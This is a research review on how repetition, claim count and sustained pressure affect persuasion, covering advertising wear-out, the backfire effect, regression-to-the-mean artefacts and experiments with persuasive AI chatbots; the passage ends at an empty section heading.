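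A listener's existing opinion may matter as much as their interest. So and Song (2023), in *Two faces of message repetition*, used five messages about reducing climate change to test the effects of repetition on 845 people. They measured fluency (how easily people took in a message) and fatigue (how tired of it they were). Among people who already favoured the position, repetition increased fluency, reduced fatigue and made the messages more persuasive. It had the opposite effect on all three among people who did not.

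This result does not fit well with the simple two-process account, in which familiarity and tedium both increase for everyone, because So and Song found no sign of growing tedium in the favourable group. However, the researchers did not randomly assign people's opinions, so other differences between supporters and opponents could explain some of the pattern. The result for opponents was also a reduction in persuasion, which could be wear-out without any boomerang.

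A tester who reports only the average could miss the effect of repetition, because gains among supporters and losses among opponents can cancel out.

Harvard Chan School's *Lessons learned*, which summarises the study for health communicators, recommends repeating a message to people who already agree, to get them to act, and finding another approach for those who don't. The petition trials by Hackenburg and colleagues fit the first recommendation, because most of the additional signatures came from people who already supported the petition. Whether people who don't agree need another approach may depend on what the persuader adds. In the *Science* trials, listeners who initially disagreed moved further than average when a chatbot answered them with facts, so opposition alone doesn't make a longer attempt counterproductive.

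### When extra repetition or extra claims make people suspicious

People tend to rate a statement as more credible if they have seen or heard it before, which psychologists call the truth effect. It is strongest when the wording stays the same. Koch and Zerback, in *Wiederholung und Wahrheit* ("Repetition and Truth"), tested it with election slogans, varying how often people saw one slogan. Repetition made the slogan more credible, but only among people who already knew something about the topic. Credibility also appeared to rise and then fall as repetitions increased.

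Koch and Zerback's *Helpful or Harmful?* (2013) offers a reason for such a fall. Repetition directly made a statement seem more credible, but it also made readers more aware that someone was trying to persuade them, which reduced their trust in the communicator and the message. This resembles the warning experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, except that here the repetition itself alerted readers to the persuasion attempt.

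How repetition affects people's view of the communicator isn't settled. *Repeating Statements Increases Source Credibility* (2025) reports four preregistered experiments and found that repeating statements made their source seem more credible. This is compatible with the contrary result if a few repetitions make a source seem reliable and many make it seem pushy, but a single experiment would have to test both ranges to show that.

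*Effects of Message Repetition and Negativity on Credibility Judgments and Political Attitudes*, a study of campaign posters, uses "boomerang" more loosely, to mean that a message loses credibility when it is repeated too often. A slogan may still win votes after losing some credibility.

Listeners can also become suspicious when a persuader makes too many different claims. In Suzanne Shu and Kurt Carlson's *When Three Charms but Four Alarms* (2014), people read one to six positive claims about things such as a shampoo, a breakfast cereal or a politician (Prus, 2014). In an example from Priceonomics, the longest description of the cereal called it healthier, better tasting, crunchier, sweeter, organic and made with higher-quality ingredients. Three claims made a better impression than either two claims or four or more.

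Shu and Carlson argue that a fourth claim reminds people that the source wants to sell them something. People then become sceptical and "discount all claims", Carlson said, according to CBIA's *In Marketing Three's a Charm*. To test this, the researchers attributed the same claims either to the cereal's own packaging or to a neutral source such as a consumer magazine. Impressions peaked at three claims only when the source had a reason to persuade.

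In Wharton@Work's *For Effective Persuasion, Turn the Focus off of Yourself* (2014), the negotiation writer Mario Moussa suggested a simpler explanation, that people find a set of three orderly. The comparison above counts against order being the whole reason, because if it were, three claims should also work best from a neutral source.

Another possibility is that the later claims are weaker. *"Top 10" reasons*, a 2016 paper, found that adding mildly favourable reasons to highly persuasive ones made the message less persuasive, because people seem to average the reasons instead of adding them up. Suppose a listener rates three reasons at 8 out of 10 and four more at 4. The total rises from 24 to 40, but the average falls from 8 to 5.7. To tell averaging from suspicion, a tester can make the later reasons as strong as the earlier ones. Persuasion should then still fall if listeners are becoming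 suspicious, but not if they are only averaging.

Researchers writing for the Rotman School of Management predicted that a social media post with nine arguments would make its writer seem both more expert and more biased than a post with three, so the two impressions would cancel out. If so, a test could find no difference in persuasion even though readers reacted strongly in both ways. A tester would detect these reactions only by asking about each one.

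Three claims is not a general limit. *When the "Charm of Three" Fades* (2022) replicated the peak at three, but only among consumers who did not picture the product as they read. The experiments also used short lists of unsupported praise. In the *Science* trials, instructing chatbots to use facts and evidence made them more persuasive and raised their claim density, even though a conversation gives listeners time to question each claim.

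### Advertising campaigns and fundraising reminders

Advertisers care about the turning point because they pay for each additional showing. Schmidt and Eisend (2015), in *Advertising Repetition*, pooled experiments and found that attitudes were most favourable at about ten exposures. Recall rose linearly and did not level off before the eighth exposure. Attitudes and memory can therefore respond differently to the same schedule, as Cacioppo and Petty also found.

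The peak at ten showings is an average over many advertisements and audiences, so an advertiser can't assume that the eleventh showing of a particular advertisement will do harm. Some campaigns could have peaked at four showings and others at twenty. Pooling also smooths out sharp reversals. If each advertisement's effect dropped suddenly, but after a different number of showings, the combined curve would bend gently.

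WARC reports that a later study by Jennifer Lee Burton and colleagues found that consumers tolerated more than ten exposures, compared with three to ten in earlier research. They think the increase in media in people's lives is part of the reason. If so, a turning point measured for one generation of listeners may be out of date for the next. Tellis (1997), in *Effective Frequency*, had already rejected both the view that a few exposures are always enough and the view that constant repetition always works.

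Outside the laboratory, the number of advertisements a person sees is rarely random. Someone who spends all evening online will see more display advertisements than someone who looks at one page, and may also buy more online for reasons unrelated to advertising. Advertisers also tend to show more advertisements to people who seem likely to buy. A company that compares customers by the number of advertisements they saw can therefore mistake these differences for an effect of repetition, or miss a real effect.

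*Location, Location, Location* (Johnson, Lewis and Reiley, 2016) describes a field experiment on Yahoo with about three million customers of a clothing retailer. Customers were randomly assigned to see the retailer's display ads, unrelated ads, or an even mix of the two. Sales rose with the share of the retailer's ads. This comparison can show that more advertising helped within that range, but not how much more the retailer could have bought before sales began to fall.

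Sales also don't measure all the harm repetition can do. For *The Hidden Costs of Nudging* (2018), Damgaard and Gravert worked with a Danish charity that asked for donations by email, and randomly varied who received a reminder. The reminder increased donations, but it also substantially increased unsubscribes from the charity's mailing list. The researchers argue that some recipients found reminders annoying and left to avoid future ones.

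The reminder worked if the charity counts only donations, but whether it was worth sending also depends on what the people who unsubscribed would have given later. To take invented figures, suppose that a reminder to 10,000 people brings in 20 more gifts of £30, or £600, and causes 100 more people to unsubscribe. If those 100 people would have given an average of £2 a year each, the charity loses £200 a year, which cancels the £600 gain after three years. The reminder would then be below the turning point for this month's donations but beyond the break-even dose for donations over five years.

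The people who donate after a reminder may not be the ones who unsubscribe. A reminder may prompt a donor who forgot the first email and irritate someone who had already decided not to give. Neither person's attitude to the cause need change, since unsubscribing may express only a dislike of the emails. Tests of persuaders that can contact people again should therefore record who opts out, as well as what the remaining recipients think or do.

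### Why no single number carries over

The studies put the largest effect at anywhere from three to more than ten repetitions, but they did not repeat the same thing.

| Study | What each added unit was | Where the effect was largest |
|---|---|---|
| Cacioppo and Petty | Another hearing of the whole message | 3, out of 1, 3 and 5 |
| Shu and Carlson | Another positive claim | 3, out of 1 to 6 |
| Schmidt and Eisend | Another exposure to an advertisement | About 10 |
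| Burton and colleagues | Another exposure to an advertisement | More than 10 |

Three hearings of a speech with several arguments may include a dozen or more claims, so although both results are three, they don't support each other. A 25-second advertisement between parts of a programme also demands less of a listener than a speech replayed as soon as it ends.

The interval between repetitions matters too. Janiszewski, Noel and Sawyer (2003) reviewed 97 studies of verbal learning and found that the effect of spacing on memory depended on the material and the circumstances in which people encountered it. These studies measured memory rather than persuasion, but both of Berlyne's processes plausibly depend on timing, since a pause gives people time to forget the message and recover from their irritation. Ten attempts to persuade someone over ten days could therefore have a very different effect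 from ten attempts in ten minutes.

The delay before the final question also affects the result. Johnson and Watkins (1971), in *The effects of message repetitions on immediate and delayed attitude change*, had people hear a message once or five times and measured their attitudes immediately and four weeks later. Repetition helped the change in attitude last, especially when the source was highly credible. Five hearings could therefore be too many to change attitudes most in the short term, but still work better than one hearing when attitudes are measured a month later.

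A conversation differs from all of these settings because the persuader can respond. On a second attempt, the persuader may answer an objection to the first, which could delay the turning point. But a chatbot that repeats its request after the listener has said no may seem more insistent than a repeated advertisement, which could make the turning point come sooner.

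## How often persuasion really reverses

Several of the repetition experiments had no group that could reveal a boomerang. Researchers who study how to correct false political beliefs test for one more directly. They show one group a false claim followed by a correction, and another group only the claim. If the corrected group believes the claim more than the other group does, they call the result the backfire effect.

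### One famous result and 52 further issues

In *When Corrections Fail* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2010), people read mock news articles containing a politician's misleading claim, with or without a correction. The best-known article was about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. Among conservatives, 32% of those who read only the claim agreed that Iraq had such weapons before the American invasion, compared with 64% of those who also read the correction.

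The result was fragile from the start. Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer (2020) point out in their review of the field, *Searching for the Backfire Effect*, that liberals accepted the correction in the first experiment and that conservatives as a whole did not reverse in the second. The effect reappeared only among conservatives who considered Iraq the country's most important problem. Journalists and science bloggers nevertheless often described backfire as the normal response to any correction.

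Wood and Porter's *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019) reports five experiments with more than 10,100 people. They chose 52 polarised issues on which theory predicted a reversal, and found no correction that made people believe the falsehood more. Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018) quotes their finding that corrections significantly improved accuracy on 85% of issues among liberals, 96% among moderates and 83% among conservatives.

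An earlier draft by Wood and Porter, with 8,100 people and 36 issues, did contain one reversal. According to Poynter (2016), it again concerned Iraqi weapons and depended on how the researchers worded the correction. The original finding may therefore have been more than chance, but it doesn't seem to extend to other topics or even other wordings.

Wood and Porter measured factual beliefs, so their results are weaker evidence about policy opinions, which persuaders usually want to change. Someone can accept that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction and still support the war. In the three experiments reported in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, Guess and Coppock (2018) measured opinions as well as factual beliefs.

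In the first study, a nationally representative American sample saw invented research for or against gun control, or no research, within weeks of the 2016 mass shooting in Orlando. In the second, people watched two videos about the minimum wage. In the third, people with clear views on the death penalty read two invented reports on whether it deters crime. The table shows the groups most likely to reverse, opponents who saw favourable evidence and supporters who saw unfavourable evidence. A boomerang would appear as a minus sign in the opponents' column or a plus sign in the supporters' column.

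| Topic | People | Outcome | Opponents, favourable evidence | Supporters, unfavourable evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gun control | 2,122 | Share wanting stricter laws | +2 points | −7 points |
| Minimum wage | 1,169 | Preferred hourly wage | +$0.60 | −$1.70 |
| Death penalty | 686 | Belief that it deters crime, from 1 to 7 | +0.31 | −0.36 |

The minimum wage figures compare two one-sided videos with one video from each side, and the death penalty figures measure the effect of one extra one-sided report. The last two participant counts come from *Errata*, a later list of corrections that leaves the paper's conclusions unchanged. Some shifts in the table are not distinguishable from zero, and opponents of gun control in particular may not have moved at all.

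Across all three experiments, 23 of 24 estimates had the expected sign. The exception was a tiny, statistically insignificant shift among supporters of gun control. Guess and Coppock report that this pattern would be very unlikely if both signs were equally probable. The direction is consistent, but their calculation overstates the certainty because it treats the estimates as independent, even though the same people answered several related questions.

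The experiments also used different comparison groups. The gun control experiment had a group that received no information, while the minimum wage experiment had a group that watched neutral videos about wage law. Compared with that group, opponents who saw two favourable videos wanted a minimum wage about $1.20 higher, so the result doesn't depend on using the mixed videos as the baseline. The death penalty experiment had no group that read nothing. The closest was a group that read two inconclusive reports.

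Guess and Coppock modelled that third experiment on a famous 1979 study by Lord, Ross and Lepper. Students for and against the death penalty read the same mixed evidence, and each side reported becoming more extreme. But the study had no comparison group that read different evidence or none, so it couldn't show how the students' views would have changed otherwise.

A second version of the backfire theory holds that a correction can strengthen a myth by making it more familiar. Corrections usually repeat the myth, and repeated statements seem more credible, which is known as the truth effect. Swire-Thompson and colleagues trace this idea to an unpublished study of a flu vaccine leaflet, which other researchers failed to replicate. They also cite a meta-analysis of ten studies that found no significant difference between corrections that repeated the myth and those that did not. *Correcting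 vaccine misinformation* reports that a replication of a 2017 experiment, with better measures and a follow-up a week later, also failed.

### How a false reversal arises

Swire-Thompson and colleagues compared how researchers had measured belief. Studies found a reversal on 37% of measures that used a single question, but on only 8% of measures that combined several. Single-question measures accounted for 81% of all reversals.

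A person's answer to one question depends partly on chance, such as how they read the wording or where they happened to click. Averaging several questions reduces this noise. With a noisy measure, a correction that works slightly can appear harmful just as easily as it can appear very effective, but a surprising reversal may attract more attention. The comparison between single-question and multi-question measures shows only a correlation, since studies with single questions may also have differed in topic or size.

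Noise causes a more systematic error when a tester sorts people by their first answer. Suppose everyone's real agreement with a congestion charge is 60 out of 100, but each answer they give is 10 points too high or too low, with equal probability. The tester labels the half who first say 70 supporters and the half who first say 50 sceptics. A persuader then raises everyone's real agreement by 4 points.

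| First answer | Average second answer, control | Average second answer, after persuasion | Change after persuasion | Real effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 ("supporters") | 60 | 64 | −6 | +4 |
| 50 ("sceptics") | 60 | 64 | +14 | +4 |

The supporters appear to have turned against the charge, although the persuasion worked. They first answered 70 only because chance pushed their answers up. Chance was unlikely to push all of them up again, so their later answers were likely to fall, an effect called regression to the mean. The "supporters" in the control group heard no argument, and their answers also fell by 10 points, so a drop alone doesn't show that persuasion backfired.

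The size of the error depends on reliability, which is how closely people's answers agree when they answer the same question twice. If *r* is the correlation between the two answers, and the average and spread stay the same, then without any persuasion

expected second answer = average + *r* × (first answer − average)

Swire-Thompson and colleagues illustrated the problem with simulated questions whose reliabilities were 0.40 and 0.85. A listener who starts 30 points above the average should fall by 18 points on the first question and by 4.5 on the second. A persuader with a real effect of 5 points would therefore seem to lower this listener's score by 13 points on the first question and raise it by half a point on the second.

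Regression to the mean makes persuasion appear to backfire among people who already agree with the persuader. Among opponents, it makes the persuader look more effective than it is. It can also mislead a tester who measures opinion after every push. Listeners with the highest scores after the third push will tend to score lower after the fourth, even if the fourth push did nothing.

A 2015 experiment by Horne and colleagues measured the vaccine attitudes of 315 adults before and after they read one of three texts. Attitudes that were least favourable at the start improved most, while those that were most favourable declined. The researchers attributed this decline to regression to the mean.

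Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022) tested this explanation in *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability*. Americans rated 21 false statements from 0 to 10 and rated them again three weeks later. One group read a correction after each first rating and the other did not. In the first experiment, with 388 people, an average of 12.7% of the corrected group raised their belief in a statement by at least two points, compared with 24.0% of the uncorrected group. Some of the increase in the uncorrected group came from the truth effect, because people found the statements slightly more believable the second time. Without a control group, a tester might have concluded that corrections backfire for one person in eight.

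The researchers had recruited those two groups at different times, but a second experiment, which randomly assigned 532 people, gave the same result. In both experiments, belief increased after a correction most often for the statements people rated least consistently (correlations of −0.61 and −0.73 with reliability). Increases weren't more common for statements people considered important, although they should have been if people were defending their worldview. With only 21 statements, the experiments could have missed a modest link with importance.

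Some researchers avoid regression to the mean by measuring belief only once, after the message, and comparing two randomly assigned groups. This works well in large samples, but small groups can differ before they read anything. If the group that reads the correction happens to include a few more committed conservatives, the difference between the groups could look like a backfire effect. Swire-Thompson and colleagues therefore recommend measuring belief in both groups before and after the message.

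Analysing subgroups can also produce a false reversal. Researchers have reported backfire among people with unfavourable views of vaccines, people worried about side effects, Republicans, Republicans with a strong interest in politics, and well-informed supporters of Sarah Palin. *Limited and Mixed Evidence for System-Sanctioned Change to Protect the Environment*, a replication of a study of climate messages, found signs of a reversal among left-wing participants instead. If all these reversals had one cause, they should keep appearing in the same kind of person.

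Searching many subgroups makes a chance finding likely. Suppose a message has no effect on anyone, and a tester checks 20 separate subgroups with the usual 5% standard of significance. Each has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant change in the wrong direction, so the chance of at least one false boomerang is

1 − 0.975²⁰ ≈ 40%

A subgroup effect is much stronger evidence if the tester named the subgroup before seeing the data. Nyhan and Reifler labelled their exploratory analysis as exploratory, but later accounts often omitted the label.

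### Twitter accounts that argued for three months

Most of these experiments used one short message. Yang, Qureshi and Zaman studied longer exposure on Twitter in *Mitigating the Backfire Effect Using Pacing and Leading* (2020). Their automated accounts followed users who had posted hashtags hostile to immigration, and 1,336 who followed back became the subjects.

One account argued for immigration once a day for three months, from late October 2018 to late January 2019. A second account used a method the researchers call pacing and leading. It posted against immigration in the first month to win the users' trust, expressed doubts in the second, and argued for immigration in the third. Both accounts also liked the posts of a randomly chosen half of their followers. A control account posted nothing during these three months, and none of the accounts posted in the fourth.

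The researchers counted tweets containing the word "illegals", a derogatory term for immigrants. Their published counts give the following rates per 10,000 tweets.

| Period | Control | Arguing | Arguing with likes | Pacing and leading | Pacing and leading with likes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 17 | 15 | 20 | 18 | 16 |
| Month 1 | 28 | 23 | 37 | 31 | 28 |
| Month 2 | 21 | 25 | 39 | 29 | 16 |
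| Month 3 | 34 | 42 | 59 | 56 | 41 |
| Silent month | 15 | 26 | 33 | 30 | 27 |

The arguing account liked some users' posts, and in months 2 and 3 those users used the word significantly more often than the control group. The researchers call this a backfire effect and suggest that the likes drew attention to the arguments. Users who received pacing and leading with likes used the word least often in month 2, but by month 3 they no longer used it less often than the control group.

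The comparison with the control group is weak. That group had only 107 people, who posted between 34 and 88 relevant tweets in each period, so a few prolific users could have changed its rate. The researchers also assigned users to accounts before knowing who would follow back. About 15% followed the control account, compared with 24% for the arguing account and 21% for the other, so the groups may have contained different kinds of people. In the silent month, when no account posted, all four treated groups used the word more than the control group did. Yang, Qureshi and Zaman could not explain this, but an unusually low month in the small control group would produce that pattern.

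The likes provide a fairer comparison, because the researchers assigned them at random among users who had already followed. But even before the arguing began, the users assigned to receive likes from the arguing account used the word about 32% more often than the others. The gap was 63% in month 1, 53% in month 2 and 39% in month 3. If the likes made arguments backfire, the increase over the initial gap had nearly disappeared by month 3, when accumulated pressure was greatest.

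Even a reliable increase would not show that people had become more hostile to immigration, because nobody asked the users for their opinions. A user may mention immigration more often because an account keeps raising it, and use their usual word each time, without changing their view. They may be rehearsing counterarguments, or replying to other people about the news. The rate rose in every group in month 3, when a dispute over border wall funding had shut down part of the US government. Someone could also become more hostile and express it in other words. The experiment measured a real and possibly harmful behaviour, but a tester shouldn't treat it as evidence of a change of belief.

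### Heavy pressure and reversals hidden in the average

The large experiments establish fairly well that a single factual message rarely produces a boomerang on average, even among people whose politics it contradicts. The results for initial opponents in Hackenburg and colleagues' *Science* trials suggest the same is true of conversations. A tester who finds an average boomerang after one polite factual message should therefore check the measure and the control group before looking for a psychological cause.

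There is much less evidence about sustained pressure. Guess and Coppock discuss one experiment, by Redlawsk, Civettini and Emmerson in 2010, that varied how much unwelcome information people received. Its theory predicted that people would resist a small amount and give way to a large amount, the reverse of wear-out. Small amounts had no detectable effect, while large amounts moved people in the direction of the information. But each increase added information, so the result may not apply to a persuader that has run out of arguments and keeps asking.

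Most corrections leave people free to draw their own conclusions, so the failed replications are compatible with the boomerang effect that Bessarabova reported under a strong threat to freedom. The replications show that disagreeable facts alone usually don't cause a reversal, but they don't show how people respond to someone who demands their agreement.

A positive average can also hide a minority who reverse. Nobody can observe an individual reversal directly, because each person either meets the persuader or doesn't, and we never see the other outcome. Guess and Coppock therefore say that their results can't rule out individual reversals.

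They looked for indirect signs in the spread of opinions. If *Y*₀ is the answer a person would give without the message and *τ* is the message's effect on that person, the variance of answers after the message is

Var(*Y*₀) + Var(*τ*) + 2 Cov(*Y*₀, *τ*)

When everyone moves by the same amount, the last two terms are zero and the spread does not change. When some people move forwards and others move back, Var(*τ*) is positive and the spread usually grows. But the spread can also grow when everyone moves forwards by different amounts. It can also stay the same despite reversals if people who would otherwise have given low answers gain the most, because the covariance is then negative and can offset Var(*τ*).

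After Guess and Coppock allowed for the number of comparisons, the spread in the death penalty experiment did not increase by more than chance could explain. In the minimum wage experiment, the standard deviation of preferred wages was $2.77 after the neutral videos and $4.28 after one of the mixed pairs. The wider spread could mean that some viewers reversed, or that some moved much further than others.

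Guess and Coppock also used a statistical model to estimate how favourable information affected each participant, and the estimate was positive for 93% of them. According to the later corrections, repeated runs of a newer version of the model gave 97.7% to 99.6%. Such a model estimates effects from the characteristics that researchers recorded, so it gives the same estimate to two people who look identical in the data, even if only one of them resents being told what to think.

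## What AI studies show about longer and denser persuasion

Several studies of AI persuasion varied or recorded the number of claims, turns or sessions, or how forceful the AI was. None randomly assigned how many times the AI pushed each listener, so they offer only indirect evidence about the effects of repeated pressure.

Researchers have also randomized only some aspects of how much persuasion people receive. When they didn't randomize the number of claims, people who were enjoying a conversation may have prompted the AI to make more of them, which would make the claims look more effective than they were.

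### Claims in a conversation

Hackenburg and colleagues counted the fact-checkable claims in more than 91,000 conversations from the *Science* trials. Across the eight instructions they gave the models, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion (interval 0.23 to 0.38). They randomly assigned the instructions, but not the number of claims. An instruction to use facts and evidence may also change how relevant or confident a reply is, so the full 0.30 points can't be attributed to the number of claims.

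In the same trials, the reward model added 1.15 claims per conversation and 2.32 points of persuasion among the open models. By a rough calculation, at 0.30 points each, the extra claims would account for only about 0.35 of those points, so the reward model must have picked better claims or improved the replies in some other way.

In the later trials against expert humans, Hackenburg and colleagues did experimentally vary how many claims the AI could make. They randomly assigned some listeners to an AI that had to write at the length and speed of an elite debater. The table compares this restricted AI with the unrestricted AI and with the debaters who had received coaching.

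| Persuader | Words per message | Delay before a reply | Turns | Claims per conversation | Effect compared with unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 second | 6.5 | About 37 | – |
| Restricted AI | 55 | 92 seconds | 6.4 | About 12 | −4.2 points |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 seconds | 4.7 | About 5 | −4.1 points |

The restriction made the AI 4.2 points less persuasive (interval 2.8 to 5.5). Conversations in the two AI groups had almost the same number of turns, so longer conversations do not explain the difference. Listeners rated the restricted AI's arguments, and how much they had learned from it, about 12 points lower on a 100-point scale. The gap was about half as large for how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the chat.

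Getting a model to deliver a set dose took some work. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked for messages of a certain length, some models regularly wrote too much and others too little. The researchers therefore reset the requested length each day:

next target = (*E* − *p* × *M*) / (1 − *p*)

Here *E* is the intended average length, *p* is the share of the sample already collected, and *M* is the model's average length so far. If the intended average is 51 words and the model has averaged 60 over the first 40% of the sample, the next target is (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6, or 45 words. The method corrects the average, but individual listeners still receive messages of different lengths, and later listeners get shorter messages than earlier ones.

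The researchers then compared 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. The persuasive effect rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the average number of claims:

effect = *a* + *b* × ln(claims)

This line accounted for 89% of the variation among the 13 averages (R² = 0.89). Under such a curve, every doubling of claims adds the same number of points, so each claim adds less than the one before. A curve drawn through the two AI groups alone has a *b* of 4.2 / ln(37/12), or about 3.7, so doubling the claims would add 2.6 points. One extra claim would add about 0.3 points after 12 claims and about 0.1 after 37.

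The results show diminishing returns up to an average of about 37 claims. A logarithmic curve always rises, so fitting one can't reveal a turning point, but the close fit makes a large drop within the tested range unlikely. The fit doesn't show what would happen at 80 or 150 claims, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a rapid stream of claims could leave people unable to tell what matters. Because each of the 13 points is an average, the fit could also hide a minority of listeners for whom more than ten claims was too many.

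The number of claims doesn't seem to explain the restriction's full effect. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies an increase from about 3 to about 5. The restricted AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters but was no more persuasive. If persuasion followed the curve through the two AI groups, the restricted AI would have led the coached debaters by roughly 3 points.

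The delay may be one reason, because a listener who waits a minute and a half for each reply has time to think of objections. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the unrestricted AI's long, fast messages left less time for this. The debaters were even slower, though, so the delay can't explain the tie unless people had some other advantage over the AI. No group received short messages without a delay or long messages with one, so the trial measures only the combined effect of length and speed.

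Hackenburg and colleagues also could not tell why making more claims is associated with more persuasion. They offer three possible explanations, which have different implications for what happens when a persuader keeps going.

Each claim may add a little support of its own. If so, the persuasive effect should grow until the persuader runs out of good claims or the listener loses patience.

Making more claims may instead raise the chance that a listener hears the one argument that suits them. If each claim independently had a 5% chance of being that argument (an invented figure), the chance of hearing it within *n* claims would be 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 46% after 12 claims, 85% after 37 and 98% after 74. The effect would level off because almost everyone would already have heard the argument that suits them.

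Listeners may instead treat the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, without weighing each one. Padding would then work for a while, but it could fail suddenly if listeners started to see the length as a sales technique, as Shu and Carlson's readers seemed to do at the fourth claim about a product.

Inaccurate claims did little to reduce persuasion. In the *Science* trials, the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. In the expert trials, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with listeners' sense that it had lied or made things up. A model that runs out of true claims and starts inventing false ones may therefore remain persuasive, so a tester who sees persuasion continue to rise should check whether the later claims are accurate.

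### Shorter replies about conspiracy theories

A randomised comparison on another subject found that short replies were no less persuasive than long ones. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, asked American adults to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, and had a chatbot argue against it. In their first experiment, with 1,290 people, belief in the theory fell by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale after the standard conversation.

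One group talked to a chatbot instructed to keep its replies as short as possible while still being persuasive. It wrote 588 words and made 17.7 claims per conversation, compared with 1,226 words and 26.2 claims in the standard conversation. After adjustment, belief fell 2.7 points more in this group than with the standard conversation, but the interval runs from 1.5 points less to 6.9 points more.

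This result is compatible with the expert trials. Cutting claims from 26.2 to 17.7 is a much smaller change than cutting them from 37 to 12. On the curve through the two AI groups above, the smaller cut would lower persuasion by 3.7 × ln(26.2/17.7), or about 1.5 points, which is at the edge of Costello and colleagues' interval. Their experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points. The two teams also counted claims differently, so the comparison is rough.

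Removing the evidence weakened persuasion far more than removing words did. Another group talked with a chatbot that had to persuade without facts, counterarguments or reasoning, though it still said that the theory was false. It used stories, metaphors and appeals to empathy instead, and belief fell by only 3.8 points. A persuader that runs out of evidence and keeps talking may have a similarly small effect, although in this experiment the evidence was missing from the start.

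These comparisons don't show the effect of repetition. A persuader that goes from 12 claims to 37 usually gives the listener new information, and nobody in these trials heard the same 12 claims three times.

### One message or a whole conversation

Costello and colleagues came closest to randomising conversation length in their second experiment, with 903 people. One group had the standard conversation, another read a single message written for them, and a control group chatted about cats and dogs, firefighters or medical care.

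| Group | Average fall in belief (points) | Left before the final rating |
|---|---|---|
| Control conversation | 1.4 | 2.4% |
| Single message | 11.8 | 0.8% |
| Full conversation | 14.6 | 5.1% |

After adjustment, the single message had an estimated 79% of the conversation's effect (interval 58% to 101%). In the *Science* trials, a 200-word text had about two thirds of the effect of a conversation with the same model. Both results fit diminishing returns over turns, but comparing one message with several can't show whether the effect peaks somewhere in between.

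Dropout makes the comparison slightly less reliable. More people left the full conversation than the single message, and some of them may have left because the chatbot annoyed them. When Costello and colleagues counted everyone who left as unmoved, the conversation's advantage fell from about 2.9 points to 2.2. Even 2.2 points would overstate the advantage if any of those people had become more convinced of their theory.

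### Beliefs measured after every turn

Researchers can also ask listeners for their opinion after every message. Moore and colleagues did this when collecting human conversations for their work on simulated listeners. In one set, 84 people discussed the proposition that social media are making people stupid. GPT-5 sent each of them four messages, and they rated their belief before the conversation, after each message and at the end.

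The researchers sorted the resulting paths into two groups with *k*-means, a method that divides cases into a chosen number of groups so that each case is close to its group's average. The 44 people in the first group barely moved, ending an average of 0.04 closer to the persuader's side on a scale from 0 to 1. The 40 people in the second group ended an average of 0.44 closer. They moved a long way early in the conversation, then drifted part of the way back and settled.

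The average change across all 84 people was about 0.23, which describes neither group well. A tester who saw only that figure might think everyone had shifted by a similar, moderate amount.

The drift back looks like wear-out, but the data can't establish that it was. All 84 people received all four messages, so we can't tell whether people who stopped after two would have kept their larger shift. The second group also consists of people who moved a lot, so regression to the mean would pull some of their later answers back.

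The same effect could also explain some of the early movement. Moore and colleagues had the persuader argue against whichever side the listener started on, and 54 of the 84 listeners started at 65 out of 100 or higher. Any chance fall from those high first answers would count as persuasion, and most of it would come at the second answer. A control group that answered the same question five times while talking about something else would show how large this effect is. The study had a control group with an unrelated conversation, but it had only nine people and was not part of this analysis.

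Moore and colleagues point out that repeatedly asking the question can itself encourage people to stabilise their responses. Someone who has just said 40 may feel committed to that number. The researchers describe the two patterns as provisional and say that the division mostly reflects how far people moved overall. *K*-means would have returned two groups even if people's movement had varied smoothly from none to a great deal.

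GPT-5's instructions limited each message to 300 characters, so its four messages totaled about 200 words at most. The unrestricted AI in the expert trials wrote more than that in an average turn. Four turns with one persuader may therefore contain less persuasion than one turn with another.

### Acceptance over five turns

Sasaki and Inaba (2025), in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, studied 480 people in Japan over a five-turn conversation in which a chatbot recommended healthier eating. The conversation had four versions, with 120 participants in each. In one version, the participant talked only to the persuader. In the other three, a second chatbot joined as a fellow listener. It doubted the advice at first, and in two of these versions it was persuaded in the third turn.

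After the conversation, participants reread each of their own messages and rated from 1 to 5 how far they had accepted the advice when they wrote it. Among those who talked only with the persuader, acceptance rose significantly from the first turn to the second, but did not change significantly from the third to the fourth or from the fourth to the fifth.

This again fits diminishing returns, with no sign of a fall by the fifth turn, though a change that isn't statistically significant could still be a small gain or loss. Participants also rated the messages from memory, so someone who ended the conversation in agreement could remember steady progress towards it, whatever they had felt at the time. Moore and colleagues avoided this problem by asking questions during the conversation, but those questions interrupted it.

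When the second chatbot accepted the advice in the third turn, participants' own acceptance jumped in the same turn. When it never accepted, their acceptance did not rise significantly between the second and third turns, and their overall change in attitude was 0.36 points smaller on the 5-point scale than with the persuader alone. An event in a particular turn can thus affect how acceptance changes as much as the number of turns does. For the same reason, a tester who always saves the strongest argument for the fifth push will find a jump in acceptance at that push.

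Sasaki and Inaba also randomly assigned some participants to extra turns that contained no persuasion. In one of the versions where the second chatbot came to agree, it first had a five-turn chat with the participant about exercise, sleep or cleaning. Attitudes changed by 0.43 points more in that version than in the one without the chat. So a longer conversation can be more persuasive even without additional pushes. If a study lets the group that receives more pushes talk for longer, some of the difference it finds may come from familiarity.

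Participants in the experiment reported beforehand how they usually ate, and afterwards how they would like to eat. Most people would like to eat better than they do, so the change within any one group overstates the persuasive effect. Comparisons between groups avoid this problem because everyone answered the same two questions.

### Three sessions over a month

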